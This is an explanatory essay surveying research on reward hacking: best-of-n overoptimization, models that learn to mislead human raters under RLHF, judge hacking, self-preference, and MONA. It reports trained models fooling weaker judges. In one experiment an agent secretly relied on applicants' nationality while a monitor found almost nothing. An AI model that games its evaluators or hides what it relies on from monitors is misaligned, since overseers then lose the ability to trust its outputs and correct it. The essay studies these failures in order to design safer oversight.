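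For best-of-n sampling, this formula fitted the large model's score:

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model, and d measures how far the chosen answers are from what the original model would usually write. The score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, picking by score is no better than taking the first answer. The distance grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.2 with 10 to 1.9 with 100 and 3.2 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000.

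Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall. If scores were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, and noise made up half of the variation in scores, plans that scored 8 points above average would really be 4 points better than average, on average. The city would typically get a worse plan than the score suggested, but higher-scoring plans would still be better on average. For the true score to fall, the errors have to follow a different pattern, such as a few terrible plans getting very high scores.

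The same experiments suggest that training isn't always worse than picking. At equal scores from the small model, the two methods gave fairly similar true scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Training is riskier because developers can continue it for thousands of steps and its effects stay in the model. Picking from a hundred plans considers only those plans and doesn't change the model that proposed them.

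With more data, developers can usefully move a model further from the original, but the amount of data needed rises steeply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the human judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly with the square root of whichever was smaller, the permitted distance from the original model (measured as d²) or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To use twice the distance, a developer would need to square the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million. A screen that learns from what residents thought of finished projects will never have that many, since each project takes years.

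Two papers study best-of-n sampling. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) traces the problem to errors at the extremes, which can make the top-scoring answer a poor one when there are many candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall of the true score as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. A city therefore shouldn't count on the favourable middle column of the table.

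A designer can draw a plan at random, with better odds for higher scores, so that a single overrated plan isn't certain to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on robots with 75 candidate actions and found that it helped modestly, because the best degree of randomness for safety was not always the best for completing the task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, a very capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective tends towards catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the right amount of restraint gives valuable results. That amount is hard to find because developers see the screen's score and not the true one.

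### Approval that rises without better answers

Those experiments used a model in place of human evaluators, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models for approval in the usual way, with no instruction or incentive designed to produce deception. The models either answered questions about a long passage and defended their answers, or wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

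| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, a stand-in for evaluators' quick checks | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the approval signal, not from training itself.

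The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators would presumably have caught more with an afternoon instead of ten minutes. But an official reviewing the city's plans may well have only ten minutes too.

### Language models in the judge's seat

A screen replaces the human evaluator with a model, and experiments from 2026 show much the same pattern with model evaluators. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems. A judge model answered yes or no to whether each solution was right, without seeing the correct answer, and the training rewarded solutions that made "yes" more likely. Across twelve pairings, the judges accepted between 16 and 56 percent of wrong answers at the start and between 47 and 99 percent late in training.

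With a judge of 3 billion parameters, acceptance of the smaller model's new answers rose from 57 to 91 percent, while their accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 percent, and accuracy stayed at 33 percent. As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. This raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judge can't fully explain why the smaller model failed to improve.

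The pattern also appears in much stronger systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder maths problems, using approval from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. Approval kept rising after accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and began to fall. They then had the model that solved the problems also act as a critic, arguing to the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

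An approval screen could also use a critic to argue that a plan will do harm. But the critic's arguments, too, are aimed at persuading the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no limit on critique length, the critic won on almost every problem, and they had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer.

They also found that a weaker judge led to faster failure, and they think the danger arises when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang's results suggest that the judge's accuracy matters more than the gap between judge and model, though twelve pairings were too few to tell which explanation is right. Either explanation supports using the most accurate screening model available.

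However, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to whether it will stay accurate when models are trained for its approval. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. A judge with 14 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.88 with it, where 1 is perfect. But models trained for the smaller judge's approval eventually got nearly top marks from it while their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

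Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one of these models had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b too. In a separate test judged by GPT-4.1, its answers won about 90 percent of the creative writing comparisons against a reference model. A city that checked its screen with a second, stronger model could get the same false reassurance. The high correlations between models' and people's moral ratings also come from fixed tests, so they don't show that a model's predictions would stay accurate if they were used as a training target.

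Training against a strict judge can work much better. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), tightening the judge cut one model's wrong answers from 31 to 2 percent and another's from 18 to 0.4 percent. But the models also refused more often, including on questions they could have answered correctly. Different judges also tended to reject the same correct answers. A model trained this way to propose plans for a city might stop suggesting sterile mosquitoes at all. When a screen wrongly rejects such a plan, an official can notice and appeal, but after training nobody sees the error because the model never writes the plan.

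### When a model judges its own plans

The simplest filter uses the same model to write the plans and to judge them. That model may be lenient towards its own plans, a bias called self-preference. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found that model judges favour answers from models similar to themselves.

How much a model's bias toward its own plans matters depends on how its predictions are used. If the model adds 0.1 to the predicted approval of everything it writes, a plan that should score 0.65 will pass a threshold of 0.7, but a designer who knows about the bias can raise the threshold to 0.8. If the model picks from a hundred of its own plans, adding 0.1 to each doesn't change their order. The order does change when the plans come from several models, or when the bias is largest for plans containing mistakes the model often makes, and a different threshold can't correct it.

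Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own judgments of its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20 percent.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
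| A larger model from the same family (14 billion parameters) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, from another family | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, from another family | 76% | 92% |
| Three families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Self-preference explains only part of this. Gemma was more lenient than the model itself both before and after the training, and every judge accepted more wrong answers afterwards. Most of the problem seems to be that all the judges tend to miss plausible mistakes. Still, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 26 points when the model judged itself and by only 9 when Llama was the judge, so using a judge from another family can help.

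Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without working through the problem. With normal reasoning, the gap between the pass rate and actual accuracy was about 9 to 13 points instead of 74. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a proposing model that rarely writes harmful plans gives a bad judge few of them to reward. Picking the best of many answers also produced the effect, so it didn't depend on training.

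When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one in front of it, it accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers instead of 71.9 percent. This is another reason to have a screening model forecast a plan's results before it reads about the promised benefits. The gain would probably be smaller for plans, because two maths answers either match or don't, while two forecasts about groundwater can differ in many ways, and the screening model may overlook the wells in both.

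### Rewarding foresight or hindsight

If developers do train the proposing model on approval, they have to decide when the approval should come. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for giving it in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step earns credit for all the rewards that follow from it, so an agent can learn a long strategy that pays off even if no overseer understands why. Their method limits the credit for each step:

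ordinary training: reward for this step + all later rewards

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

An agent trained with MONA can still make long plans, but it is rewarded for a step only if the step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

In one experiment, an agent had to rewrite loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The experiment was designed so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality 100 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the monitor found almost nothing, but the agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and changing only the nationality on an application affected its decisions. With MONA, the agent did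 about as well as it could without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The researchers then replaced the advance rating with one based on results. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and approval of the rewritten text depended on how that decision turned out. The dependence on nationality came back. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to.

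Advocates of hindsight reply that an overseer who rates a step in advance is rewarding an expected result that may not happen. In the RLHS experiments, shoppers fared much better with the chatbot trained on simulated results than with the one trained on first impressions. Farquhar and colleagues concede that under MONA an agent still gains by making the overseer expect a good result, and that the method doesn't prevent flattery or any other fault that fits within a single step. They would address those faults by giving overseers better help, which they consider safer for future systems that surpass people, but they don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

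An overseer who rates plans in advance may also reject good ones. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would have marked it down. Judging plans in hindsight has limits too, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture causes and effects in long processes with many stages.

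Whether hindsight or foresight looks better depends largely on how much the agent controls between the rating and the result. Hindsight looks better for a shopping chatbot, because once it has given its advice, the television either has the right features or doesn't. Foresight looks better for an agent that runs the city's spraying programme for thirteen years, because the agent also influences what residents find out in that time. Rewarding it for their approval at the end would reward anything that kept them content, including their ignorance about the wells.

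Using the screen only as a veto, and never to train the model that proposes plans, avoids most of this dispute. The screen can then predict what residents would think in the thirteenth year without rewarding the model for bringing that opinion about. It can still let a bad plan through, either because it wrongly predicts approval or because residents will in fact approve, never having learned about the residue. Training on the same predictions would teach the model to write more such plans.

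Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, because the faults that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. A city that wants to keep its veto effective therefore has a reason not to train on it. This takes discipline, because developers are training on the veto's decisions if they use accepted plans as examples for the next version of the proposing model. They are also selecting on those decisions if they test five models and keep the one whose plans pass most often.

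An official can undo some of the benefit even without using the scores to choose. If a hundred plans pass the veto and the official takes the cheapest, that may well be the pesticide plan, and the calculation with 63 percent applies again. The city could detect this by having engineers, without seeing the scores, compare a random sample of the chosen plans with accepted plans that the official didn't choose. If the chosen plans are harmful more often, the city's selection method favours the harms that its screen misses.
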